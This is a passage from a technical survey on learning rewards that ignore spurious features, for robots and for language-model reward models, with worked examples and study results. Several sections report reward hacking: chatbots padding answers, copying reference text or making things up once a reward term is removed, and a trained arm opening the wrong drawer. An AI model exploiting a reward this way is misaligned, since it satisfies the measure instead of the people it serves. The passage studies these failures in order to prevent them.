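People did behave differently, however. The great majority of those who heard the feature's name said they emphasised it, while those who had watched the robot often misjudged what it had failed to learn. Naming a feature also made people less careful about the others, which is the assumption behind the separate β values. In the task about distance from a person, for example, participants' average distances from the laptop were spread more than three times as widely as with no guidance.

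The question did not significantly change the workload of teaching (p = 0.480) or the time it took. Participants still had to guide the same arm through the same movement. Some said they preferred watching the robot because it gave them a concrete path to correct. Others liked hearing exactly what to focus on.

The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. They also told participants beforehand that all four features mattered, so the study couldn't test whether a question distinguishes people who overlooked a feature from people who don't care about it. An owner who doesn't care about the laptop might still avoid it after hearing that the robot is uncertain about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot first ask whether the feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does.

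Even people who cared about the laptop understood the question in two ways. Some showed the robot a safe working distance and came closer to the laptop than they had without guidance. Others moved as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed, from 0.378 with no guidance to 0.380, but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 to 0.137. The researchers propose showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name. The robot could also use a preference comparison between a route at a moderate distance and one much further away to learn which the owner meant.

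## Counterfactual demonstrations

A counterfactual demonstration is a trajectory showing what a robot would have done had one aspect of the scene been different. After a failure, the robot can use one to show its user a change that would have made it succeed. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) uses these demonstrations to find out which visual details the user wants the robot to ignore. The method adapts a camera-based policy rather than a reward, but a reward learner also needs to know which details to ignore.

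### Finding the smallest change

In one example, a factory trains a robot on ceramic and metal mugs. A new owner asks the robot for a mug that happens to be glass, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner can't tell whether the mug's material, the mug's location or the table caused the crash. Since the robot has no successful trajectory to compare with the failed one, the owner demonstrates the right movement once.

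The method describes the scene as a list of visual concepts, such as each object's colour and material. A scene editor changes entries in the list and produces the matching image. The program then runs the policy in edited scenes and looks for the smallest edit that makes it act as the owner did:

minimise Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s′)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s_cf)ᵢⱼ], subject to |a_cf(t) − a_h(t)| < ε at every step t

Here s′ is the starting image of the failed scene, s_cf is the edited image, and Φ turns an image into its list of concepts. The sum counts the entries, indexed by object i and concept j, that differ between the two images' lists. The policy's action in the edited scene is a_cf, the owner's is a_h, and ε is the tolerance.

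Suppose the actions are three forward movements of the hand in centimetres, the owner demonstrates (10, 10, 5), and ε is 2.

| Edit | Entries changed | Policy's actions | Largest difference from the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (10, 2, 0) | 8 |
| Table becomes white | 1 | (10, 3, 0) | 7 |
| Mug becomes ceramic | 1 | (10, 9, 5) | 1 |
| Both | 2 | (10, 10, 5) | 0 |

The method chooses the ceramic mug because that one edit is already within the tolerance, although making both edits matches the owner more closely. The search needs only the policy's actions, so it works without access to the policy's weights or training data.

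The owner now watches the failed attempt and the counterfactual, and says whether the mug's material matters. Two owners could give the same demonstration and answer differently. One would accept any mug, so she says material is irrelevant. The program copies her demonstration with a mug of every material on its list, keeps the actions unchanged, and fine-tunes the policy on all the copies. The other wants a cold drink in a glass mug and would send back a ceramic one, so she says material matters. The program then fine-tunes the policy on only her original demonstration. This avoids training the robot to treat all mugs alike, but the robot also has no data from which to learn to leave ceramic mugs on the shelf.

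### What people could do with the counterfactuals

Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated domains:

- 2D Navigation, where an agent moves to a coloured goal
- Minigrid, where an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal
- VIMA, where a robot arm places one object on another, with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours

The researchers trained each policy on a narrow set of scenes, then changed an object's colour or shape, added a distracting object, or moved something. Location was not on the list of concepts, so when something was moved, the correct answer was that no listed concept had caused the failure.

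In a pilot study, five people tried to name the relevant concepts in VIMA without counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. Two named too many because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three named too few. For example, when asked about putting an object on a blue pan, they named the goal's colour but not its shape, because they didn't imagine scenes where the goal wasn't a pan.

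Twenty people then gave 240 responses in the main experiment. They identified the changed concept more accurately with counterfactuals than from the failure alone in all three domains (p < 0.001), with the largest gain in VIMA. The improvement is not very surprising, because the counterfactual shows the same scene with the cause of the failure changed. In the written procedure, participants also see each failure first without the counterfactual and then with it, so a second look may have helped. An automated expert supplied the demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how well the search works with clumsy ones.

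Participants also judged whether the concept mattered for a goal the researchers had assigned. When it did matter, they correctly rejected the counterfactual 79 per cent of the time. For example, they should reject a red object if the task is to reach the blue one. Errors here are harmful because the program would then train the robot to ignore something the user cares about.

More accurate feedback reduced the number of demonstrations the robot needed for fine-tuning, partly because the program can vary the right concept instead of everything. In VIMA, varying one object's colour turns a demonstration into 81 examples, while varying its colour and shape together requires 2,349. "I want to demonstrate with just one mug," Peng says in MIT AeroAstro's *A faster way to teach a robot*. However, the researchers varied the correct concept as often as participants had identified it, and a random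 one otherwise, rather than training on each participant's answers. They also measured effort by the number of demonstrations, which leaves out the time people spend studying counterfactuals.

Seeing counterfactuals may not teach people to diagnose new failures by themselves. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) showed 60 people crashes of a simulated car. Half saw an alternative sequence of actions that would have prevented each crash, and half saw only which action to change. On new crashes without explanations, the two groups identified the right action almost equally often (42.59 and 42.22 per cent), but those who had seen the alternatives felt more confident (p = 0.034). This suggests that people need a new counterfactual for each new failure. The result doesn't contradict that of Peng and colleagues, because the study changed actions instead of scenes.

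### A known list, a reliable editor and a simple cause

The search can edit only the concepts on its list, and Peng and colleagues assume that the list covers some of the possible causes of failure. If the real cause is missing, the search may find nothing, in which case the user at least knows to look elsewhere. It may also find an unrelated edit that happens to restore the right actions, and the user then answers a question about the wrong concept.

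Failures with several causes are harder to diagnose. If the robot fails only when a mug is both glass and blue, changing either property fixes the failure, and the objective doesn't favour one change over the other. If each property causes failure by itself, the search has to change both. A VIMA object has 108 possible edits that change only its shape or only its colour, but 2,240 that change both. The researchers tried the edits exhaustively, using privileged information about the order of the objects. Their users also couldn't express a mixed preference, such as accepting blue and green mugs but not red ones.

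A simulator can change a mug's material exactly, but a real robot needs a generative image editor and a way to predict what would happen next, such as a world model (a network that generates video of the consequences of actions). World models are still unreliable for diagnosing failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) measured how well they track the failures of five policies. The best had an average correlation of 0.402, compared with 0.814 when the benchmark compared its reference with itself. *FailureGen* (2026) transfers recorded failures to new scenes and generates videos of them, but it has to label and filter the results because the motion may succeed in the new scene or the video may contain visual errors.

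Some tools work without generating the robot's behaviour. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits a robot's camera images and measures how unusual the edited images are for the policy, to predict which changes will harm performance. This could narrow down the possible causes of failure, but it doesn't show a user what the robot would do.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that fine-tuning on extra demonstrations in some conditions could make a robot worse in others, so an adapted policy needs to be tested beyond the scene where it first failed.

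### Is it the feedback or the extra data?

The edited copies might help only because they add variety. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this from image classification. In its simplest dataset, a classifier must classify the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness usually matches the square's. A generator alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then checks whether the square itself changed. If only the background changed, the image joins the training data with its original label, and the classifier trains again. Nobody has to list the possible cues beforehand, because the classifier's mistakes determine the edits.

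The classifier improved when the teacher was a person, a network trained on data without the false correlation, or a program that knew where the square was. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier's performance fell to chance. Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from augmentation alone. The result with the random teacher shows that the answers have to be informative, but random answers also add wrong labels to the data, which harms the classifier in itself.

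Another of their comparisons isolates augmentation better. It varies the images with the same underlying image generator but no teacher. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged equally over images with and without the misleading cue in each class:

| Task | Misleading cue | Original classifier | Augmentation, no teacher | Counterexamples, network as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background | 51.1 | 54.9 | 94.5 |
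| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's equipment and staining | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Type of ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 65.9 | 65.9 | 83.9 |

Augmentation alone had no effect in three of the five tasks. The method worked on the squares even when the cue matched the label in every training image, as with the laptop and the desk mat. But the human teacher handled only the squares, where the right answer is easy to see, and the network teacher used data free of the false correlation, which would rarely be available in practice. The results also depended heavily on the image generator. With a second generator, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1, and a third lowered accuracy on the cancer task to 48.4.

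### From a policy to a reward

A reward learner can use a person's answer to make altered copies of preference comparisons, much as the mushroom experiments did by swapping unmentioned features. Suppose route A passes 10 centimetres to the left of the laptop and route B passes 30 centimetres to the right. The owner prefers B and says that the mat doesn't matter. An editor can then move the mat while the routes and the recorded choice stay the same. The last three columns show the probability of choosing B under different weights on the laptop and the mat:

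| Centre of the mat | Distance of A and B from the mat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the laptop | 10 cm, 30 cm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 40 cm to the right | 50 cm, 10 cm | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 20 cm to the left | 10 cm, 50 cm | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

Only the laptop reward gives the same prediction throughout. Moving the mat to the right rules out the mat reward, but only moving it to the left rules out the weights (3, −2). Varying an irrelevant concept widely is therefore safer than changing it once.

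The diagnosis carries over less well. The search would have to plan a new route in every edited scene, so a difference from the demonstration could come from the planner rather than the reward. In the mug example, the reward may even be correct, and the policy may fail only because it doesn't recognise glass. Merker and colleagues accordingly describe the method as finding gaps in the situations a policy has covered, rather than in the evidence about each feature.

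Copying actions also works only when the edit leaves the right movement unchanged, as when a mug's colour is changed. If the laptop is moved, the best route changes, but a reward based on distance from the laptop would still be correct.

### Edited scenes in reward learning

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changes the scene before asking for a preference. One task is to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics. The program samples several possible sets of reward weights and plans the best route for each. It searches for an arrangement of objects in which a choice between two of these routes would give high information gain about the weights, then asks the person to choose. The questions are therefore not limited to a fixed scene, provided that the simulator can move the relevant objects and the reward already has features for them.

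In a study, 25 people each answered six questions per task. On the table task, the median correlation between the learned and assigned rewards was 0.97 with the designed questions, 0.75 with random routes in random scenes, and 0.51 with a method that kept the scene fixed. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but the corresponding difference on a navigation task (0.78 against 0.57) was. Participants also reported less mental workload with the designed questions.

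Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CREStE*, use the word "counterfactual" for alternative routes through an unchanged scene. Their delivery-style robot plans a path, and where it departs from an expert's, an operator marks which of several alternatives are unacceptable. The reward is then trained to increase

J_E − [αJ_S + (1 − α)J_π]

where J_E, J_S and J_π are the total rewards of the expert's route, the rejected routes and the robot's current behaviour, and α sets the importance of the rejected routes. The whole system, including a new vision network, needed 70 per cent fewer human interventions than earlier ones. But rejected routes have the same limit as other questions from a fixed scene.

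Other projects edit data without asking a user what matters. *World-Gymnast* (2026) and *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (2025) add distracting objects to robot images and treat them as irrelevant. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) keep a video but change its instruction, so that a success at one task becomes a failure at another. These relabelled videos, along with shortened ones, gave them 54,135 examples for training and testing a general reward model. *CounterAlign* (2026) also learns a reward from relabelled demonstrations.

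Relabelling did not fully teach the reward model which object an instruction meant. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used RoboReward's larger model to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer. Success rose by 5.9 percentage points, but failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer rose by 11.6 points. With another reward model, Robometer, success rose by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9.

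Luo and colleagues repaired Robometer's reward by editing the scene. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the images again, and has Robometer score them. An arm that opened the wrong drawer then gets no reward for doing so. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from moving the objects back. On a real arm, policies trained with the repaired reward succeeded about as often as those trained with the original, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials rather than 24.2 per cent.

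This repair uses no human labels because the instruction determines what counts as irrelevant. Relying on the instruction alone is risky in a home. If the arm knocks over a glass while opening the drawer, the simulator stands the glass up again before Robometer scores the attempt, so the reward can't penalise the spill unless the owner has said that the glass matters too.

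## Feature-level human feedback in language-model reward models

Learned rewards for text, like those for robots, can depend on the wrong features. Developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write responses that score highly. The reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a number, and it is trained on the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula.

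Length, formatting and agreement with the user are well-known spurious cues. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is a cold paragraph about the physiology of anxiety. People prefer the first for its sympathy, but a reward for bullet points would predict the same choice.

Collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't fix a reward model's reliance on features such as length. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that this reliance can persist even with unlimited data. Length may directly predict which response wins, or it may correlate with real quality, in which case the model gives length some of the weight that belongs to quality.

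Length is a harder cue to handle than the desk mat because it sometimes matters. Someone who asks for a full explanation wants a long answer, so a reward model can't simply ignore length.

### Rating each attribute

One remedy is to ask people about each aspect of a response separately. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three annotators per response. The researchers filtered out about half of the annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts with two rated responses each, and trained a language model to predict all five ratings.

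Training a chatbot requires a single reward, so they combined three of the predicted ratings:

R = 0.65·helpfulness + 0.8·correctness + 0.45·coherence

Verbosity and complexity have no weight in the formula. The researchers chose this formula because it best separated good from bad responses in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response. The annotators supplied the ratings but did not help choose the weights.

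Suppose someone fitted the weights to preference comparisons instead, and every comparison set a detailed, correct answer against a terse, mistaken one. Suppose also that the better answer scores 2 points higher on helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and that the two score the same on coherence. The formula above puts the better answer ahead by 1.3 + 1.6 = 2.9. Moving 0.6 of the weight from correctness to verbosity gives the same lead, 1.3 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2.9, so no one could tell from the comparisons which weights are right.

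For example, a concise answer might be rated 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 1 for verbosity, while a rambling one might be rated 3 for helpfulness and correctness and 4 for coherence and verbosity.

| Weights (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, verbosity) | Lead in training | Concise answer | Rambling answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.65, 0.8, 0.45, 0) | 2.9 | 7.60 | 6.15 |
| (0.65, 0.2, 0.45, 0.6) | 2.9 | 5.80 | 6.75 |

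With the second set of weights, the rambling answer scores higher despite its mistake, so a chatbot trained on this reward would learn to pad its answers.

Giving verbosity no weight may not be enough, because the other ratings can already favour long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a model, ArmoRM, to predict 19 attributes and found that most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity. They corrected each score rᵢ by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

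r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ·r_verbosity

Each λᵢ was chosen so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity over a reference set of responses. A small network then sets the weights according to the prompt, so that safety can count for more when a prompt invites a harmful answer.

This correction also penalises length that the user wanted. If λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, a complete proof with a helpfulness of 4 and a verbosity of 4 falls to 2. A partial proof with a helpfulness of 3 and a verbosity of 1 falls to 2.5 and now scores higher.

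ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built from. But the two models differ in their attributes and weights as well as the verbosity correction, so the result doesn't show how much the correction helped.

Rating more attributes does not clearly improve accuracy. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that the same language model scored 92.4 on RewardBench when trained on all five ratings and 93.0 when trained on helpfulness alone. But RewardBench measures general accuracy, so it is a weak test of whether attribute ratings reduce reliance on length.

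The length of chatbots' responses is weak evidence that scoring attributes separately might keep a reward from favoring needless length. After Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a chatbot on their three-attribute reward with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, its average response shortened from 1,514 to 1,497 characters. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used PPO with a single overall reward, responses grew from 1,729 to 1,843 characters, and with another algorithm they grew to 2,200. However, the studies used different starting models, and the longest responses also did much better on a test that adjusts for length, so the extra text may have been useful.

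### Forcing the reward through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named scores that the whole reward must pass through. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity and readability. The reward is a weighted sum of the concept scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. Each label states which of two responses is better on one concept, much like the per-feature comparisons of mushrooms.

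Collecting ten labels for every pair would take a lot of work, so the method requests only the labels with the highest expected information gain. The model learned the concepts faster than it did with randomly chosen labels, but it predicted overall preferences no better. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so the experiment didn't test how consistently people could provide them.

The name "concept" means little without these labels. For example, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) includes a baseline whose 32-unit "concept layer" learns from preferences alone, so one of the units could represent response length.

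### Marking errors in the text

People can also point to the part of a response that is wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked crowd workers to mark errors in answers that a small language model had written from reference passages. The workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and false or unverifiable facts, and noted missing information. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs.

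The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. Relevance earns +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, factuality earns +1 or −1 for each sentence, and completeness gives one score for the whole answer. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, the total reward is

R = 0.3·Σ relevance + 0.5·Σ factuality + 0.3·completeness

Suppose an answer has two short sentences, both relevant but one false, and a completeness score of 1. Its reward is 0.6 for relevance, 0 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, which totals 0.9.

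These weights can still reward padding. A short sentence that is true but irrelevant gets −0.3 for irrelevance and +0.5 for being true, so adding it raises the total by 0.2. Lowering the relevance weight increases this gain, and when the researchers reduced it from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer became 46 per cent longer.

They then used 200 test questions to compare a model trained on the three rewards with one trained on overall preferences. Human evaluators found fewer irrelevant passages and fewer factual errors in the answers from the three-reward model. The evaluators rated its answers more complete in 19.5 per cent of cases and less complete in 9.5 per cent. The difference in overall quality was smaller, with 30.5 per cent of its answers rated better and 24.5 per cent rated worse.

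Specific questions also seem easier to answer consistently. Workers agreed more about each type of error than about which answer was better overall. The completeness model correctly predicted which answer people judged more complete 70.9 per cent of the time, while the overall model correctly predicted which they preferred overall 57.2 per cent of the time.

### Training on people's written reasons

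ReCouPLe used short reasons to separate size from colour in robot rewards. For text, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked annotators to explain each choice in their own words, then trained a language model to write an explanation before naming the better response. This model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0.

The explanations raised accuracy from 80.0 to 82.2 on the hard chat comparisons, which most resemble what the annotators were judging, but lowered it from 90.9 to 84.9 on maths and coding. The researchers note that the dataset was small and the explanations had no fixed structure. The training also taught the model only to imitate explanations, without ReCouPLe's constraint on the rest of the reward.

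### Right choices for unsound reasons

A generative reward model writes a judgment before it names the better response, so people can check its stated reasons. Lai and colleagues define "spurious correctness" as the share of correct choices in which the stated reason does not identify what made the response better. Correctly choosing the sympathetic answer but praising its bullet points would count toward that share.

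They compared two models of this kind, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human choices and comments. The models' accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7 and 74.1 per cent, but spurious correctness was 59.0 per cent for RRM-32B and 40.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then trained the same chatbot with each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the chatbot trained with RRM-32B got much worse on tests of maths, coding and conversation. This is another case of reward misidentification, and held-out accuracy did not reveal it.

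The R-Align training method rewards the model only if it makes the right choice and its reason matches a reference. The next table shows the method's effect on Qwen3-14B, tested on HelpSteer3. The last column is the average benchmark score of a chatbot trained with each version. The chatbot scored 53.9 before this training. The other figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Right choice | Spurious correctness | Right choice and reason | Chatbot's score |
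|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Trained on choices only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Trained with R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Training on choices alone improved accuracy but made the reasons worse. Across the reward models the researchers tested, how often a model got both the choice and the reason right correlated at 0.947 with the chatbot's final score, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of models, so the exact values are uncertain.

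Most of the reference reasons came from a language model, Gemini-3-Pro, rather than from people. For HelpSteer3, it merged comments from human annotators. For most of the training data, it received the prompt, both responses and a label marking the preferred one, and was told to explain why that response was better. If an annotator had chosen a response for its bullet points, Gemini-3-Pro would probably still have given a plausible reason, just as people in Wu's study justified swapped choices.

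Gemini-3-Pro also judged whether reasons matched the benchmark's references. Its judgments agreed closely with people's on 53 cases (F1 of 0.90), but all of these came from HelpSteer3, where the references were based on human comments. The chatbot's training also automatically failed any response more than 40 to 60 per cent longer than a reference answer, so sound reasons were not the only control on length.

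### Rubrics

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a response. The rating scales in *HelpSteer* (2023), which researchers wrote and people apply, are a simple example. A response earns a 4 for helpfulness if it completely fits the spirit of the request, and a 3 if it is mostly helpful but could be improved.

Language models can now write the criteria as well. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To discourage other cues, their method, Crome, also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and treats them as a tie. The loss for each tie is half the one that pulled the starts of feature traces together, so it is smallest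 when the two answers earn equal rewards. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward large differences.)

Crome raised the RewardBench accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model based on Gemma-2-9B from 79.1 to 85.5 per cent. RRM, an earlier method that also adds neutral pairs, reached 83.5 per cent but did better than Crome on the hard chat comparisons (69.2 against 65.8). A version of Crome that compares two answers directly handled 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions, better than the alternatives.

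Even with the unrelated questions, a reward model could learn to give equal scores whenever both answers are off topic and still favour the longer of two relevant answers. Nobody checked the criteria with the people whose preferences the reward is supposed to represent.

### Choosing which ties to train on

A more direct tie pairs two responses that have the same content and differ only in the cue. Moya and colleagues study which of these ties are worth using. Their experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still implies a reward, based on how much more likely the trained model is than the original model to produce a given response.

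A program, rather than people, creates the tied pairs by taking the preferred response from an existing comparison and applying a known change, such as removing every emoji. Training then treats the original and altered responses as equally good by labelling either one as the winner with equal probability.

The method first trains a model on the ordinary comparisons and uses it to score the candidate ties in one of two ways:

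- The influence score estimates how much adding a tie would reduce the model's reliance on the cue. This requires the gradient of the tie's loss and an estimate of how the rest of the training would resist the change.
- The margin score is the absolute difference in implied reward between the two responses, |m|, which only requires running the model.

The margin works because a tie changes the model's weights in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is the margin, or the difference in reward between the two versions of a response. Suppose removing the emojis lowers one response's reward by 2 and another's by 0.2. If the two edits are otherwise alike, the first tie produces 76 per cent of the maximum weight change and the second produces 10 per cent. A tie with no margin leaves the weights unchanged, because the model already gives both versions the same reward.

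The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks and reversed the correlation between cue and preference in the test data. One task was to recommend a hotel by price, distance and star rating, with seven irrelevant fields as cues. In the other, the safer response usually contained more emojis in the training data. With 500 ties chosen by the margin score, accuracy was 92.1 per cent on hotels and 68.4 per cent on emojis, compared with 74.6 and 59.3 per cent with randomly chosen ties. On hotels, 300 selected ties gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones.

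Length would be much harder to handle this way, because shortening an answer can remove something the user needed, while deleting an emoji rarely changes its meaning. The margin score could make such mistakes worse, since a large difference in reward may mean that the edit damaged the answer. People could check the highest-scoring ties before training, though the experiments did not include this step.

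### Who decides what counts

The methods differ in how much they leave to people:

| Method | Who named the features or cues | Who labelled or altered the responses | What determines the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Dong and colleagues | Researchers | Human annotators | Researchers' choice, tuned on a benchmark |
| Wang, Xiong and colleagues | Makers of eight datasets | People and language models | Preference data |
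| Laguna and colleagues | Researchers | GPT-4o | Preference data |
| Wu, Hu and colleagues | Researchers | Crowd workers | Researchers' choice |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Original and rewritten comparisons |
| Moya and colleagues | Researchers | A program | Comparisons and ties |

In none of them do the eventual users say directly how much each feature should count.

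Benchmarks labelled by language models can make human feedback look less useful than it is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best reward model with a rival trained partly on judgments from GPT-4. Their model was at most 2.2 points behind on hard chat comparisons labelled by humans, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on comparisons labelled by GPT-4.

### Where attribute labels fail

Rating two attributes separately helps only if the ratings don't simply rise and fall together. In *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness and correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.943. If both ratings are rescaled to have a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 3.9 and their difference a variance of only 0.11. Comparisons between such responses would make it much easier to estimate the combined weight of the two attributes than how that weight is split between them.

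The researchers' explanation is that nearly all the responses were coherent, so factual accuracy decided which ones were helpful. Annotators may also have given answers they liked high marks on every attribute, which would produce the same pattern. Responses that are accurate but unhelpful, or helpful apart from one clear error, would separate accuracy from helpfulness, much as moving the laptop off the mat separated the two distances.

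Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, which should make the two easier to separate. But annotators agreed less about verbosity (0.55) and complexity (0.43) than about helpfulness (0.79), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average correlation can also be low because opposite effects cancel out, if people want long answers to some prompts and short answers to others.

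A list of attributes can also omit a cue that influences annotators. Neither the five attributes in *HelpSteer2* nor the ten concepts of Laguna and colleagues include agreement with the user. If annotators find flattering answers more helpful, they will give them higher helpfulness scores, and no choice of attribute weights can remove that bias from the scores.

Finally, a chatbot can exploit the reward for an attribute even when people named and labelled that attribute carefully. When Wu, Hu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74 because the model copied large parts of the reference passages, and its answers became 76 per cent longer. When they removed the factuality reward instead, the relevance score rose from 0.52 to 0.72, but the model's short, direct answers were often made up. Both scores were reasonable measures in ordinary answers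 but became misleading without the removed reward to constrain the model.

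## Automatic invariance criteria for reward learning

Every method so far needs someone to name a feature, answer a question about one or judge which examples are alike. An invariance criterion is a training rule that asks nobody. It keeps only features whose relation to the target is the same in every training setting, where a training setting is one source of data, such as an expert, a room or a simulator. The hope is that spurious correlations vary from source to source while causal ones stay the same. (*Masked IRL* also makes a reward invariant, but to measurements that a language model has marked as irrelevant to a person's instruction.)

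### The principle and its penalty

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed the idea as a way to find causes. A causal model's predictions generally stay accurate when someone intervenes on the inputs, but other models' predictions can become very inaccurate. Their method collects every model whose accuracy is the same across settings, and this set includes the causal model with high probability. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that the method covers only linear models and that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. It also assumes meaningful causal relations among the observed variables, an assumption that fits poorly when the variables are pixels.

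Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. If green pasture appears in 80 per cent of cow pictures from one country and 90 per cent from another, the difference is a sign that pasture is an unreliable cue. The common practice of shuffling the two collections together destroys this evidence.

Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), learns features φ and a predictor w that takes them as input:

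minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w∘φ) in each setting e separately

Rₑ is the average loss in setting e. The constraint means that refitting w to any one setting e would not lower Rₑ. With squared error, this holds when the average target for a given feature value is the same in every setting.

Solving one optimisation inside another is hard, so the practical version treats the whole predictor as a single function f and adds a penalty:

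minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ(∂Rₑ(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)²]

Here w is a number that multiplies the output. If scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some setting, the derivative there is not zero and the objective adds a penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training on pooled data.

### A lamp that usually matches the verdict

Suppose a robot learns to predict whether its owner approves of a route (y = +1) or not (y = −1), and the owner approves of half the routes. Let x be +1 if the route stays clear of the laptop and −1 if not. In every room, x matches y 75 per cent of the time. Let z be the colour of a lamp that the owner is supposed to switch to green (+1) after approving and to red (−1) otherwise. The lamp matches y 90 per cent of the time in the kitchen but only 60 per cent in the study. The errors of z are unrelated to those of x.

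The desk mat would not work in this example. It is related to approval only through the laptop, so it could never predict approval better than the laptop does. The lamp follows the verdict itself, like the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' driving example.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyse problems of this form. With equal amounts of data from both rooms and a loss of ½(f − y)², their formulas give these results:

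| Predictor | Loss in kitchen | Loss in study | Average loss | Average squared derivative | Loss where the lamp matches 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4x + 0.4z | 0.204 | 0.396 | 0.300 | 0.0052 | 0.716 |
| 0.5z | 0.225 | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.0225 | 1.025 |
| 0.5x | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

Ordinary training produces the first predictor. In the pooled data, the lamp and x each match the verdict 75 per cent of the time, so they get equal weight.

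IRM yields the predictor 0.5x. The best prediction from the lamp alone is 0.8z in the kitchen and 0.2z in the study, so no single weight is optimal in both rooms. The best prediction from the laptop is 0.5x in each room. The only other predictor that meets the constraint always outputs zero, and its loss is 0.5.

With the practical penalty, the laptop predictor beats the pooled one only when λ exceeds about 14.5 (0.075 divided by 0.0052). Even then, the best predictor has a small weight on the lamp, about 0.008 at λ = 1,000, because a tiny weight lowers the loss and adds almost no penalty.

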